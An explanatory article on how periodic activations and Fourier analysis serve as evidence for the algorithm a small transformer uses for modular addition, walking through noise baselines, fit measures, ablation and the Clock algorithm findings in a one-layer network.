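# Periodic activations as evidence for the algorithm a neural network uses

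## Modular addition, Fourier analysis and what counts as periodic

Mechanistic interpretability researchers use a trained neural network's weights and internal signals to try to work out which algorithm it carries out. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come out right, without anyone specifying the algorithm, so researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. They usually guess at an algorithm and look for its traces, often periodicity. If a network adds numbers by treating them as angles, its internal signals should rise and fall in regular waves as the numbers increase. Researchers have found such waves in tiny networks trained only on arithmetic and in large language models, but these findings leave open how much the waves prove about the algorithm.

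The standard test case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed modulus p. With p = 12 this is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Many of the experiments use the prime 113. Inputs and answers then run from 0 to 112, and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs, few enough to run a network on every one. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a network can either store the answers it saw in training or apply one rule to all inputs. Both solutions fit the training examples perfectly, but only the rule gives correct answers for the remaining pairs.

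### The parts of a one-layer transformer

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It reads a, b and an equals sign. Its embedding is a table that assigns each of the 113 numbers a vector of 128 learned values, and the rest of the network receives no other information about the number. The vectors are random at the start of training, so the vector for 7 is no more likely to be close to the vector for 8 than to the vector for 90.

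The network then applies four attention heads. At the equals sign, each head divides its weight among the symbols, and these shares are its attention pattern. The head adds transformed versions of the vectors for a and b, weighted by their shares, to the vector at the equals sign. The result passes to a layer of 512 neurons, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's 128 values and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An output matrix and the unembedding matrix turn the neurons' outputs into 113 logits, one score per possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score.

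Each of these quantities is a function of the inputs, so its values can be listed or tabulated and checked for periodicity. A coordinate of the embedding is a list of 113 values, one for each number n. A neuron's activation, an attention share or a single logit is a 113 by 113 table, with one value for each pair (a, b).

Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the pairs and saw grokking, in which a network gets its training questions right early on but starts getting unseen ones right only much later, and fairly abruptly.

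### The discrete Fourier transform by hand

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p values as a sum of waves. The wave at frequency k completes k full cycles as the input runs from 0 to p − 1, and its angular frequency is w_k = 2πk/p. It comes as a cosine, cos(w_k n), and a sine, sin(w_k n). To find how much of the wave a list g contains, multiply the two entry by entry and add up the products:

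C_k = Σ g(n) cos(w_k n), S_k = Σ g(n) sin(w_k n), power P_k = C_k² + S_k².

Take p = 5 and the list (4, 1, −3, −3, 1).

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(n) | 4 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| cos(w_1 n) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| cos(w_2 n) | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The products with the first wave sum to C_1 = 9.47, and those with the second to C_2 = 0.53. Both sine sums are zero because the list is symmetric around n = 0. The powers are therefore 89.7 and 0.3. Frequency 1 has 99.7% of the total, so the list is very nearly a single wave, although its five whole numbers look arbitrary.

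Shifting the list one place gives (1, 4, 1, −3, −3). The cosine sum at frequency 1 drops to 2.93 and the sine sum rises from 0 to 9.01, but the power is still 89.7. The split between sine and cosine depends only on the wave's phase, meaning where it starts, so researchers add the squares of the two sums and report one power per frequency.

The list (4, −1, −1, −1, −1), by contrast, is 4 at the number 0 and −1 at every other number, as an entry in a lookup table would be. Its cosine sums are 5 and 5, so each frequency holds half the power. The spectrum is flat in this way for any list that differs from a constant at only one number.

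Two frequencies suffice for five numbers because k and p − k give the same wave. At whole numbers n, cos(w_{p−k} n) equals cos(w_k n), and the sine only changes sign. For p = 113, a wave with 99 cycles passes through the same 113 points as a wave with 14, up to that sign, so measurements on the 113 inputs cannot distinguish them. That leaves (p − 1)/2 = 56 frequencies to report. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full set of building blocks as one constant plus a cosine and a sine for each frequency, or 113 blocks for p = 113. The blocks are mutually perpendicular, meaning that the entry-by-entry products of any two sum to zero. Because there are as many of these perpendicular blocks as values in the list, the transform can rebuild any list exactly.

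### Every function repeats, few are sparse

The word "periodic" causes trouble here because 0 follows 112, so every function of these inputs repeats with period 113, even a table of random noise. Since 113 is prime, only a constant function repeats exactly any sooner. The wave at frequency 14 has a cycle of 113/14 ≈ 8.07 steps. Nanda and colleagues note that it comes back to 0.998 of its peak at n = 8, which is why a plot of it shows even stripes, but it returns exactly to its peak only at n = 113. Every list of 113 numbers also "decomposes into sines and cosines", so it is not a discovery that a network's embedding does.

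The useful sense of "periodic" for these networks is Fourier sparsity, which means that the function consists of waves at only a few frequencies. Not every function has this property, so it counts as a finding when one does. The key frequencies are the few that a trained network uses to produce its answer, and a Fourier spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

There is no agreed cut-off for "few". Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, calls a neuron close to single-frequency when, after the mean is subtracted, all but a small chosen fraction of its power lies in one frequency. Nanda and colleagues track the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 as the strength concentrates in a few. If five of 56 frequencies are equally strong and the rest are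 zero, the coefficient is 0.91.

An embedding consists of 128 lists, so the transform produces 128 powers at each frequency, and researchers add them up. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, use this sum for the number vectors of language models, and *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) uses it, under the name "signal", for modular addition. The reason for summing is that single coordinates have no fixed meaning. Rotate the whole 128-dimensional space, undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, and the network's outputs stay the same while all the coordinates change. The sum of squares survives the rotation. (Nanda and colleagues plot its square root, so a frequency with a hundred times the power of another appears only ten times as tall.)

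A spike in the sum at frequency k does not establish that the embedding is circular. A circular embedding places each number n at the point (cos(w_k n), sin(w_k n)), which requires two perpendicular directions of equal length. An embedding with only the cosine direction can have an equally tall spike at k, but it puts n and 113 − n at the same point on a line.

### Waves over pairs of inputs

For a neuron or a logit, the Fourier transform runs over a and b together. Each of its 113 × 113 = 12,769 building blocks is a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) writes any activation in the modular addition network as a sum of terms at paired frequencies (k_a, k_b), with k_a and k_b each running from −56 to 56, and labels the activation by the few nonzero terms.

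The position of those terms shows which combination of the inputs a function depends on. A function of a alone has only terms with k_b = 0. A function of the sum a + b has only terms with k_a = k_b, and a function of the difference a − b has only terms with k_a = −k_b. The sign of a frequency therefore matters with two inputs, though it doesn't with one. The cosine wave in a + b is the product of the two inputs' cosines minus the product of their sines, and the cosine wave in a − b is the same two products added together. A chart that shows only the sizes of the products looks identical in the two cases, so a reader has to check the signs to know whether a neuron responds to a + b.

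Part of the pattern in the logits comes from the task itself. Zhao gives the formula for a perfect answer table, which holds 1 where c is the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. For p = 113 it is

(1/113) · [1 + 2 Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c))], summed over k = 1 to 56.

Every term in the Fourier formula for the table of correct answers depends on a + b, so for any fixed c only 113 of the 12,769 Fourier components differ from zero. A network with outputs close to this table would show the same pattern whatever algorithm it used internally. But the formula uses all 56 frequencies at equal strength, so correct answers alone do not explain why a network would concentrate on five of them.

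### What a random embedding produces

Interpreting a spike requires knowing how large a spike chance would produce. Suppose the embedding is pure noise, with 113 × 128 independent values from one Gaussian distribution. The sine and cosine vectors of the transform are perpendicular, so the transformed values, suitably scaled, are also independent and Gaussian. The power at one frequency is a sum of 256 squared Gaussian values, from a sine and a cosine for each of 128 dimensions. All 56 frequencies have the same expected power, so the expected share of each is 1/56, or about 1.8%, of the total power excluding the constant term. The expected share of any five frequencies chosen in advance is 5/56, about 8.9%. The relative standard deviation of a sum of 256 such squares is √(2/256), about 9%, so a typical frequency has between roughly 1.6% and 1.9% of the power.

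Picking the frequencies after looking at the spectrum only slightly increases the share of power they would hold by chance. The largest of the 56 will hold about 2.2%, and the five largest together a little over 10%. A single frequency with 10% of the power would lie more than 50 standard deviations above its expected value.

Single neurons need a different baseline. The weights that connect one neuron to the 113 inputs form only one list, so the power at each frequency is a sum of just two squares. Under this baseline, the standard deviation of the power equals its mean. *RobustPeriod* (2020), a paper on finding periods in time series, gives the distribution and the formula for testing against it, which goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1929.

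| For p = 113, pure noise | Embedding, 128 dimensions | One list |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share per frequency | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Relative scatter | 9% | 100% |
| Typical share of the strongest frequency | 2.2% | 8.2% |
| Gini coefficient of the powers | about 0.05 | about 0.5 |

By Fisher's formula, the strongest frequency in one list must hold about 12% of the power to be significant at the 5% level. A share of 10% is therefore not significant for a single neuron, but it would be overwhelming evidence of periodicity in the summed spectrum of an embedding. Trained networks usually far exceed the threshold in both cases. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) trains 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47 and plots the strongest frequency's share for each neuron before and after training. After training, the share is almost 100% for every neuron, whereas Gaussian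 weights would average about 16% at that modulus.

Pure noise is the right baseline for a network that started from random weights and trained on modular addition, because nothing in the setup favours one frequency over another. On other data, it can be too easy to beat. *A simple test for periodic signals in red noise*, written for astronomers, warns that noise with a sloping spectrum can produce large spurious peaks and that no exact test like Fisher's exists for it. Vectors that change slowly from one number to the next have such a slope, with extra power at low frequencies. Pure noise is also a poor baseline for data that is itself periodic. For example, Fu and colleagues find spikes in the Fourier spectrum of a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

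### Fit, removal and readout

A spectrum describes a signal. The later disputes center on three other measurements: how well a formula matches the signal, whether the network depends on the signal, and what a simple probe could extract from it.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of the variation in a quantity that a fitted formula reproduces. For true values x, their mean m and the formula's values y, it is

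FVE = 1 − Σ(x − y)² / Σ(x − m)².

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for a perfect formula and 0 for one that does no better than the mean. When the formula is a sum of waves, FVE equals their share of the power. For example, fitting the list (4, 1, −3, −3, 1) with frequency 1 alone gives an FVE of 99.7%. A formula for a neuron that uses sines and cosines of one frequency in a and b, and products of two of them, has 12 coefficients to fit besides the constant. It would explain about 0.1% of the variation in 12,769 random values, so an FVE of 85% or 90% is clearly not due to chance. But FVE weights errors by their size, not by their effect on the answer, and a small remainder can still decide which of two close logits is larger.

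Ablation addresses that gap by removing or replacing part of a network's internal signal to see how its output changes. A researcher can set the part to zero or to its average over all inputs, or can transform the signal, delete chosen frequencies and transform it back. The experiment is most useful when it is run both ways, first deleting the proposed key frequencies to test whether the network needs them, then deleting everything else to test whether they are enough. The size of the damage needs careful interpretation, because a big effect shows that a part matters but not what it does. When Nanda and colleagues set their attention heads to zero, the loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers) rose to 24.3. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, about 4.7. The ablated network did far worse than that because its later layers received signals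 unlike anything in training.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a property, such as a remainder, from a network's internal vectors. Fu and colleagues train probes to predict n mod 2, mod 5 or mod 10 from a language model's vector for the number n. They report Cohen's kappa, which for T equally common remainders is (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), so that 0 is chance accuracy and 1 is perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 55% on ten remainders gives a kappa of 0.5. With 113 vectors in 128 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any labelling, even a random one, so perfect accuracy on the training numbers is not evidence that the vectors encode the remainder. The probe must be tested on numbers it was not trained on, and Fu and colleagues hold out a tenth of their 1,000 numbers at a time. Zhao stresses that even a successful probe may read a property that the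 network never uses.

### What a pattern can confirm and reject

If a network turns a and b into angles, adds the angles and reads off the answer, it needs cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n) for at least one k at an early stage. Its embedding should therefore be Fourier-sparse, and a spectrum as flat as the noise baseline would be evidence against this algorithm.

A missing periodic pattern counts against an algorithm only if the algorithm predicts that pattern in the form measured. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. The Fourier transform of its embedding is flat when the numbers are in their usual order, but has four sharp peaks when they are ordered by discrete logarithm (the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give each number modulo 113). The flat spectrum rules out waves along 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not along other orderings.

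A pattern that does appear is harder to weigh, because its value as evidence depends on the alternatives. Seeing it multiplies the odds of algorithm A against rival B by the probability of the pattern under A divided by its probability under B. Finding nearly all the power in five frequencies is decisive evidence against random weights, as the baseline shows, and strong evidence against memorisation. Nanda and colleagues expect the power of a memorised table to be spread across the spectrum, as it was for the lookup list in the five-number example.

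A periodic embedding, however precisely it is measured, cannot distinguish between two algorithms that both start from it, because the likelihood ratio is 1. Modular addition has two such algorithms. The Clock algorithm adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines of the two inputs. The Pizza algorithm adds the two circular embeddings as vectors and reads the answer from the direction of their midpoint. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares the two. Both use the embeddings cos(w_k n) and sin(w_k n), and they differ in what they do with them after attention.

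Finding the same frequencies in several parts of the network also adds less evidence than it might seem to. A neuron that reads from an embedding with five frequencies can only build its activation out of those five and their combinations, whatever it computes, so periodic neurons downstream of a periodic embedding are not independent evidence. Nanda and colleagues classed their periodicity results as "suggestive evidence" and went on to test the weights and run ablations. Telling Clock from Pizza requires a measurement for which the two algorithms predict different results, such as whether the strength of the correct logit changes with a − b.

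## 2023: Periodic embeddings, attention patterns and neurons in a one-layer transformer

Researchers saw circles in networks that do modular arithmetic before anyone had explained their purpose. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on operations modulo 97 and examined the output layer, which has one row of weights for each possible answer. They plotted the rows in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. For modular addition, the answers lay on a ring, and repeatedly adding 8 led around it. A circular embedding at frequency 12 would produce that order. Since 12 × 8 = 96 is one short of 97, adding 8 moves a number almost exactly one full turn, to a point next to where it started.

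In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to add modulo 53 and plotted its 256-dimensional input embeddings along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the vectors vary most. The plot had no visible structure while the network fitted only its training pairs, but the points formed a circle when the network became accurate on unseen pairs too. They cautioned that any method of reducing the dimensions may miss structure that is there.

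A replication, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, supports the caution. It includes a network with the same modulus and perfect accuracy whose first two principal components show only a blob. The network had learned four frequencies of similar strength, so the two components held just 29% of the variance. Projecting the embeddings onto the plane of one frequency at a time showed a clean circle for each. In a second run, modulo 113, the circle at frequency 34 was already clean by epoch 4,100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but accuracy on unseen pairs didn't pass 90% until epoch 10,017.

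None of these plots shows how a network uses a circle. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) proposed a complete algorithm in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues published the full analysis in 2023.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network turns each number into a rotation, combines the two rotations and compares the result with the rotation for every possible answer. They named this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and later papers call it the Clock algorithm. It uses the following steps for each of several frequencies k.

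1. Look up where the two inputs lie on the circle for frequency k. Write x_n = cos(w_k n) and y_n = sin(w_k n) for the position of any number n, so that a lies at (x_a, y_a) and b at (x_b, y_b). The embedding supplies these values.
2. Multiply and add these values to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle:
   cos(w_k(a + b)) = x_a x_b − y_a y_b
   sin(w_k(a + b)) = y_a x_b + x_a y_b
3. For each candidate answer c, rotate back by the angle of c:
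   cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = x_c cos(w_k(a + b)) + y_c sin(w_k(a + b))
4. Add the results for all the frequencies. The total is the logit for c.

For example, the sum of a = 100 and b = 40 modulo 113 is 27. At frequency 14, each unit is 14/113 of a turn, so 100 is 1,400/113 turns, or 12 full turns plus 44/113 of a turn. Similarly, 40 is 4 full turns plus 108/113. The two remainders add up to 152/113, or one full turn plus 39/113. The number 27 is at the same position, since 14 × 27 = 378 = 3 × 113 + 39. The algorithm doesn't need to check whether the sum exceeds 112 and subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

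Computing sines is easy for this network. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda points out that the embedding is a lookup table, so the network only has to store the right 113 values for each wave, which is no harder than storing any others. The third step is also easy, because each output has a fixed c, so x_c and y_c are constants that the network can build into its weights. The second step is the hard one, because the network has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b.

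A one-layer transformer has two places to do this. An attention head multiplies the share of weight it gives to an input by the content it copies from that input. The neurons can also do it approximately, because of the kink in their response at zero. Nanda and Lieberum give an example. A neuron that receives 0.5 + cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b), and outputs zero whenever this is negative, produces approximately

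0.71 + 0.695 cos(w_k a) + 0.695 cos(w_k b) + 0.43 cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b).

Its input contains no product of the two cosines, but its output does.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

One frequency would be enough in principle, because cos(w_k(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. But some wrong answers come very close to that maximum. At frequency 14, for example, a value of c that is 8 away from the right answer gives a cosine of almost 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and wrong answers that nearly tie with the right one at one frequency mostly fall well below it at another.

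| Frequency | Offset 0 | Offset 8 | Offset 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 almost completely cancels the near-tie at offset 8 but does little at offset 16, where frequency 52 lowers the score most. Nanda and colleagues print −0.56 for frequency 52 here, but the correct value is −0.65, which strengthens their point. All five waves peak together only at the right answer, an effect known as constructive interference. If the five have equal weight, offset 16 and its mirror image, offset 97, are the strongest of the 112 wrong answers. The right answer then leads by 5 − 2.59 = 2.41, compared with 0.0015 for frequency 14 alone.

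The size of the lead matters because the network converts logits into probabilities, and a small lead gives nearly equal probabilities unless the weights are huge. The trained network's loss on unseen pairs is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. To reach that loss with frequency 14 alone, it would have to multiply the cosine by about 10,000. With the five frequencies at equal strength, multiplying by about 7 is enough. Training included weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, so a solution with several frequencies incurs a much smaller penalty.

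### What the algorithm predicts

Each step leads to an expectation about some part of the network, and each expectation could have turned out wrong.

| Component | Clock algorithm predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Sine and cosine pairs at a few frequencies | Power spread evenly over all 56 frequencies |
| Attention and neurons | Products of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency | No products, or only products of different frequencies |
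| Logits | Waves in a + b at the same few frequencies | Waves in a alone or b alone, or frequencies that the embedding lacks |

The algorithm doesn't require periodic attention patterns, because it doesn't specify how the attention layer and the neurons divide the multiplication. A network with constant attention weights could do all of it in the neurons.

Nanda and colleagues tested these predictions on the one-layer transformer described earlier, which has four heads and 512 neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs on about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs, and it became accurate on the unseen pairs after about 10,000 epochs.

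### Six frequencies in the embedding, five in use

The first plot shows the summed spectrum of the embedding for frequencies 1 to 56. Six frequencies stand out, which Nanda and Lieberum list as 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the others are close to zero. Balcells (2024), in the step-by-step replication *Grokking Modular Addition*, by contrast plots single coordinates against the input number. These are dense zigzags that become a few spikes after the Fourier transform.

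Nanda and Lieberum call the plot "very strong evidence" that the network works in terms of waves, since the plot would otherwise be nearly flat. Their reading is fair, but it concerns how the network represents numbers, and the embedding is only the first step of the algorithm.

Nanda and Lieberum also use the height of each spike to judge how much the network relies on that frequency, reasoning that weight decay drives unused weights almost to zero. Frequency 31 is an exception in their network. It has a clear spike in the embedding, but no group of neurons works at that frequency and it does not contribute appreciably to the output. The other five frequencies with spikes are the key frequencies. Nanda and Lieberum write that they are not sure why frequency 31 is there.

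575-lab kept all 400 checkpoints of its replication, a run modulo 113, and could follow each frequency through training. Frequency 25 held 7% of the embedding's variance at epoch 12,000, and then training removed it. Frequency 6 grew to 2.8% by epoch 9,000 and fell to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. So an embedding can contain frequencies that are absent from the final solution, and frequency 31 may be such a leftover, although Nanda and colleagues don't test this. An earlier run by 575-lab, with the same settings, random seed and data, kept frequency 6 as one of five key frequencies. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding errors on the graphics processor.

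The spectrum of the embedding therefore gives only candidates for the key frequencies, which have to be checked against the later layers. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four networks with other random seeds, they picked the key frequencies from the weights that connect neurons to logits. Each network had three or four, and the sets were different. One network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Frequency 31 is unused in the main network but is a key frequency in two of these four, so the number itself is not unsuitable.

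The absence of a predicted pattern is less conclusive than the table of predictions implies. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, in place of weight decay. The embeddings of these networks are not sparse. Their Gini coefficients are between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the weight-decay networks in the same comparison and a few hundredths for random embeddings. Yet two of the dropout networks reached a loss below 10⁻⁸, better than the main network, and waves in a + b − c at six or seven frequencies explained 86% to 89% of the variance in their logits. Anyone who looked only at the embeddings could easily have ruled out an algorithm that still fits the outputs fairly well.

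### Attention patterns

At the equals sign, each head splits nearly all its attention between a and b, with only 0.1% to 0.4% on average going to the equals sign itself. The share that goes to a is one number for each input pair. Balcells describes making the structure of these numbers visible by running all 12,769 pairs through the network and arranging the results in a square, with a along one side and b along the other.

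All four squares are strikingly regular. Nanda and colleagues fitted each with a formula that has one frequency and two coefficients, where x and y are again the cosine and the sine at that frequency:

share on a ≈ 0.5 + α(x_a − x_b) + β(y_a − y_b).

| Head | Frequency | α | β | FVE | Frequencies in the copied content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.0% | almost only 35 |
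| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.5% | all five |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.1% | almost only 52 |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.9% | all five |

The formula follows from the way attention works. Before dividing its attention between a and b, a head gives each number a score that depends only on that number, so the scores form another lookup table of 113 values. The share of attention on a is an S-shaped function of a's score minus b's score. Nanda and colleagues found that one wave explains 92% to 99% of the variance in each head's scores, and that a straight line approximates the S-curve well. Replacing the curve with the line even lowered the loss slightly.

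On such a heatmap, the share is one half along the diagonal where a equals b, since equal numbers have equal scores. On either side of the diagonal, light and dark patches alternate like a chessboard turned by 45 degrees, with k repeats along each edge. With the coefficients in the table, the share ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in every head. So no head averages a and b in the same way for every input, and no head consistently attends more to one position than the other.

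The formula contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b, so the pattern alone doesn't carry out any of the multiplication in step two. The product arises only when the head applies its shares to the content it copies. Suppose the copied content includes the sine y_n for the number n, and suppose β is zero. The head then outputs

½(y_a + y_b) + α(x_a − x_b)(y_a − y_b).

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives ½ sin(2w_k a) + ½ sin(2w_k b) − sin(w_k(a + b)). The last term contains the sine of the combined angle, which the Clock algorithm needs. This term appears only if the attention pattern and the copied content share a frequency, as they do in head 0 at frequency 35 and head 2 at frequency 52.

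The heatmaps of heads 1 and 3 are as periodic as the others, but the periodic parts nearly cancel when the two heads' outputs are added. Both patterns have frequency 42, but the coefficients are opposite in sign, 0.27 and −0.04 against −0.26 and 0.04. When one head shifts its weight towards a, the other shifts by about the same amount towards b, so their shares on a always add up to about 1. The two heads also copy almost the same content, V(n), for each input n, so their combined output is about V(a) + V(b) whatever the shares are.

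The remainder is a plain sum of the two embeddings at all five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that heads 1 and 3 amplify the embedding. They speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network compensates with these two heads.

A researcher who examined only head 1 would find a periodic pattern with an FVE of 98.5% and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the head does the multiplying at frequency 42. To find the error, the researcher would have to check what the head copies and compare it with head 3. It also follows that attention does the multiplying for only two of the five key frequencies, so the products at 14, 41 and 42 must come mainly from the neurons.

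### Neurons with one frequency each

The neurons' heatmaps also repeat regularly in both directions. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activations with waves of a single key frequency in a and b, plus products of two such waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the best single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Frequency 14, for example, was the best fit for 44 neurons.

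The two-dimensional Fourier transform gives a second heatmap that is easier to read than the raw activations. Balcells explains that cells along the top and left edges hold waves in just one input, two-by-two blocks along the diagonal hold products of two waves with the same frequency, and all other cells hold products of waves with different frequencies. For these neurons, only the edges and the diagonal blocks have sizable values.

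The empty cells fit the Clock algorithm, which doesn't use products of different frequencies, such as frequency 14 in a times frequency 35 in b. A neuron could easily respond to such products, because it reads from an embedding with several frequencies, but these neurons contain hardly any. In the AXRP interview, Nanda counts nine remaining terms for each frequency: a constant, a sine and a cosine in each input, and four products. A cluster often has a hundred or more neurons, but their activations are all close to combinations of the same nine tables.

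A single neuron is still some way from computing the angle of a + b. Nanda and Lieberum publish the fitted formula for neuron 0, which explains more than 90% of its variance. With w for the angular frequency at k = 42, it reads

109 − 39[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] − 76[sin(wa) + sin(wb)] + 36[cos(wa) sin(wb) + sin(wa) cos(wb)] − 10 cos(wa) cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The bracket after 36 is sin(w(a + b)). The last two products combine into −24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b)). Neuron 0 therefore responds to the sum of the inputs and, more weakly, to their difference, but it responds most strongly to a alone and b alone. Measured by squared coefficients, the terms in a + b account for only about 11% of the variation in the formula. The heatmap's regularity comes mostly from single-input waves that the embedding already contained, and a correct network must cancel these waves before they reach the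 logits.

The other 79 neurons fall below the 85% threshold. Nanda and Lieberum describe a cluster that doesn't align with any frequency and fires on every input. Because the input to such neurons is always above zero, they pass it along unchanged and cannot multiply anything. It is unclear what the network gains from them.

### Twenty components in the logits

Nanda and colleagues applied the same two-dimensional transform to the logits and combined the strengths over the 113 outputs. Only 20 of the 12,769 components are significant. They form five two-by-two blocks on the diagonal, one for each key frequency. The edges are empty, so the single-input waves that dominate neuron 0 are absent from the logits, as the Clock algorithm requires.

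The empty edges and diagonal blocks do not by themselves confirm the algorithm, because they follow from giving the right answers, as the formula for the answer table showed. A network that had memorized every answer perfectly would have them too, but it would fill 56 blocks. This network fills only five, at five of the frequencies that stand out in the embedding. That ties the output to the representation of the inputs, and it rules out a network that takes its answers from a memorized table and uses the waves in its embedding for something else.

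Because the chart omits signs, only the network's accuracy settles that its logits follow a + b and not a − b.

### Why the evidence was only suggestive

Nanda and colleagues put the embedding, attention patterns, neurons and logits under the heading of "suggestive evidence" and reserved the word "mechanistic" for what they learned by multiplying the network's weight matrices together. The periodicity rules out chance, but the important alternative explanations are other algorithms that also use waves.

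The heatmaps are all limited as evidence against those rivals because they show what varies inside the network but not how the next layer uses it. Frequency 31 varies in the embedding but has no effect further on, and the frequency-42 variation in the attention of heads 1 and 3 cancels out. Neuron 0 contains a wave in a + b, a wave in a − b and waves in each input, but its heatmap doesn't show which of these the output weights use. Under the Clock algorithm, they use the wave in a + b and discard the rest, whereas the Pizza algorithm treats the other terms differently.

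These observations make the claim specific enough to test. Nanda says on AXRP that only ten patterns over the 12,769 input pairs should matter for the output, namely the sine and cosine of w_k(a + b) at each of the five key frequencies. If so, deleting those ten from the neurons' activations should destroy the network's ability to add, and deleting everything else should leave it intact.

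## 2023: From periodic activations to a tested mechanism

The spectra and heatmaps did not show how the output weights use the waves in the neurons. To find out, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the network's output matrix by its unembedding matrix. The product, called the neuron-logit map, has 113 rows and 512 columns, and each entry is the weight with which one neuron raises or lowers the score of one answer. The map leaves out the skip connection, which carries the vector at the equals sign past the neurons straight to the unembedding. Deleting this connection left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, so the map omits little that matters to the network's performance.

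### Ten directions in the neuron-logit map

With a table of this size, the scores could depend on up to 113 independent combinations of neurons. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the map over the answers c and found that ten combinations almost suffice, two for each key frequency. The row of weights for answer c is very nearly

Σ [cos(w_k c) u_k + sin(w_k c) v_k], summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52,

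where u_k and v_k are fixed lists of 512 weights, one per neuron. The part of the map that this formula misses has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.55% of the whole. Frequency 31, which has a clear spike in the embedding, has no appreciable weight in the map.

The map thus supplies the waves in c for the third step of the Clock algorithm. If the network uses that algorithm, the neurons must supply the waves in a + b. The sum of their activations weighted by u_k should give the cosine of the combined angle, and the sum weighted by v_k should give the sine.

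| Frequency | Size of cos(w_k(a + b)) | FVE | Size of sin(w_k(a + b)) | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.1 | 93.2% | 44.1 | 93.5% |
| 35 | 42.2 | 96.8% | 41.8 | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | 97.0% | 44.5 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 66.6 | 96.4% | 67.8 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 63.0 | 97.4% | 64.5 | 98.2% |

Each FVE in the table is for a formula with a single wave. The cosine and sine have nearly the same size at every frequency, which is necessary for the pair to trace a circle.

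The projection also shows the sign, which the charts of the logits left open. At frequency 14, the sum weighted by u_k is 44.6 times the product of the two cosines minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines. That equals 44.1 cos(w_k(a + b)) + 0.5 cos(w_k(a − b)), so the wave in a − b is almost absent. At frequency 42, waves in a + b make up 96% of the weighted sum, compared with only about 11% of the fitted formula for neuron 0, which has that frequency. The waves in a alone and b alone cancel between neurons.

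Neurons that work at different frequencies also contribute to the answer at different frequencies. For example, the output weights of the 44 neurons that work at frequency 14 have only two sizable components, the sine and cosine of w_14 c.

### Five numbers for 1.4 million logits

Over all input pairs and answers, the network produces 113³ = 1,442,897 logits. Nanda and colleagues fitted them with the formula Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which has one free coefficient for each of the five key frequencies. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's values reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the 5% that the formula omits slightly worsens the network's predictions.

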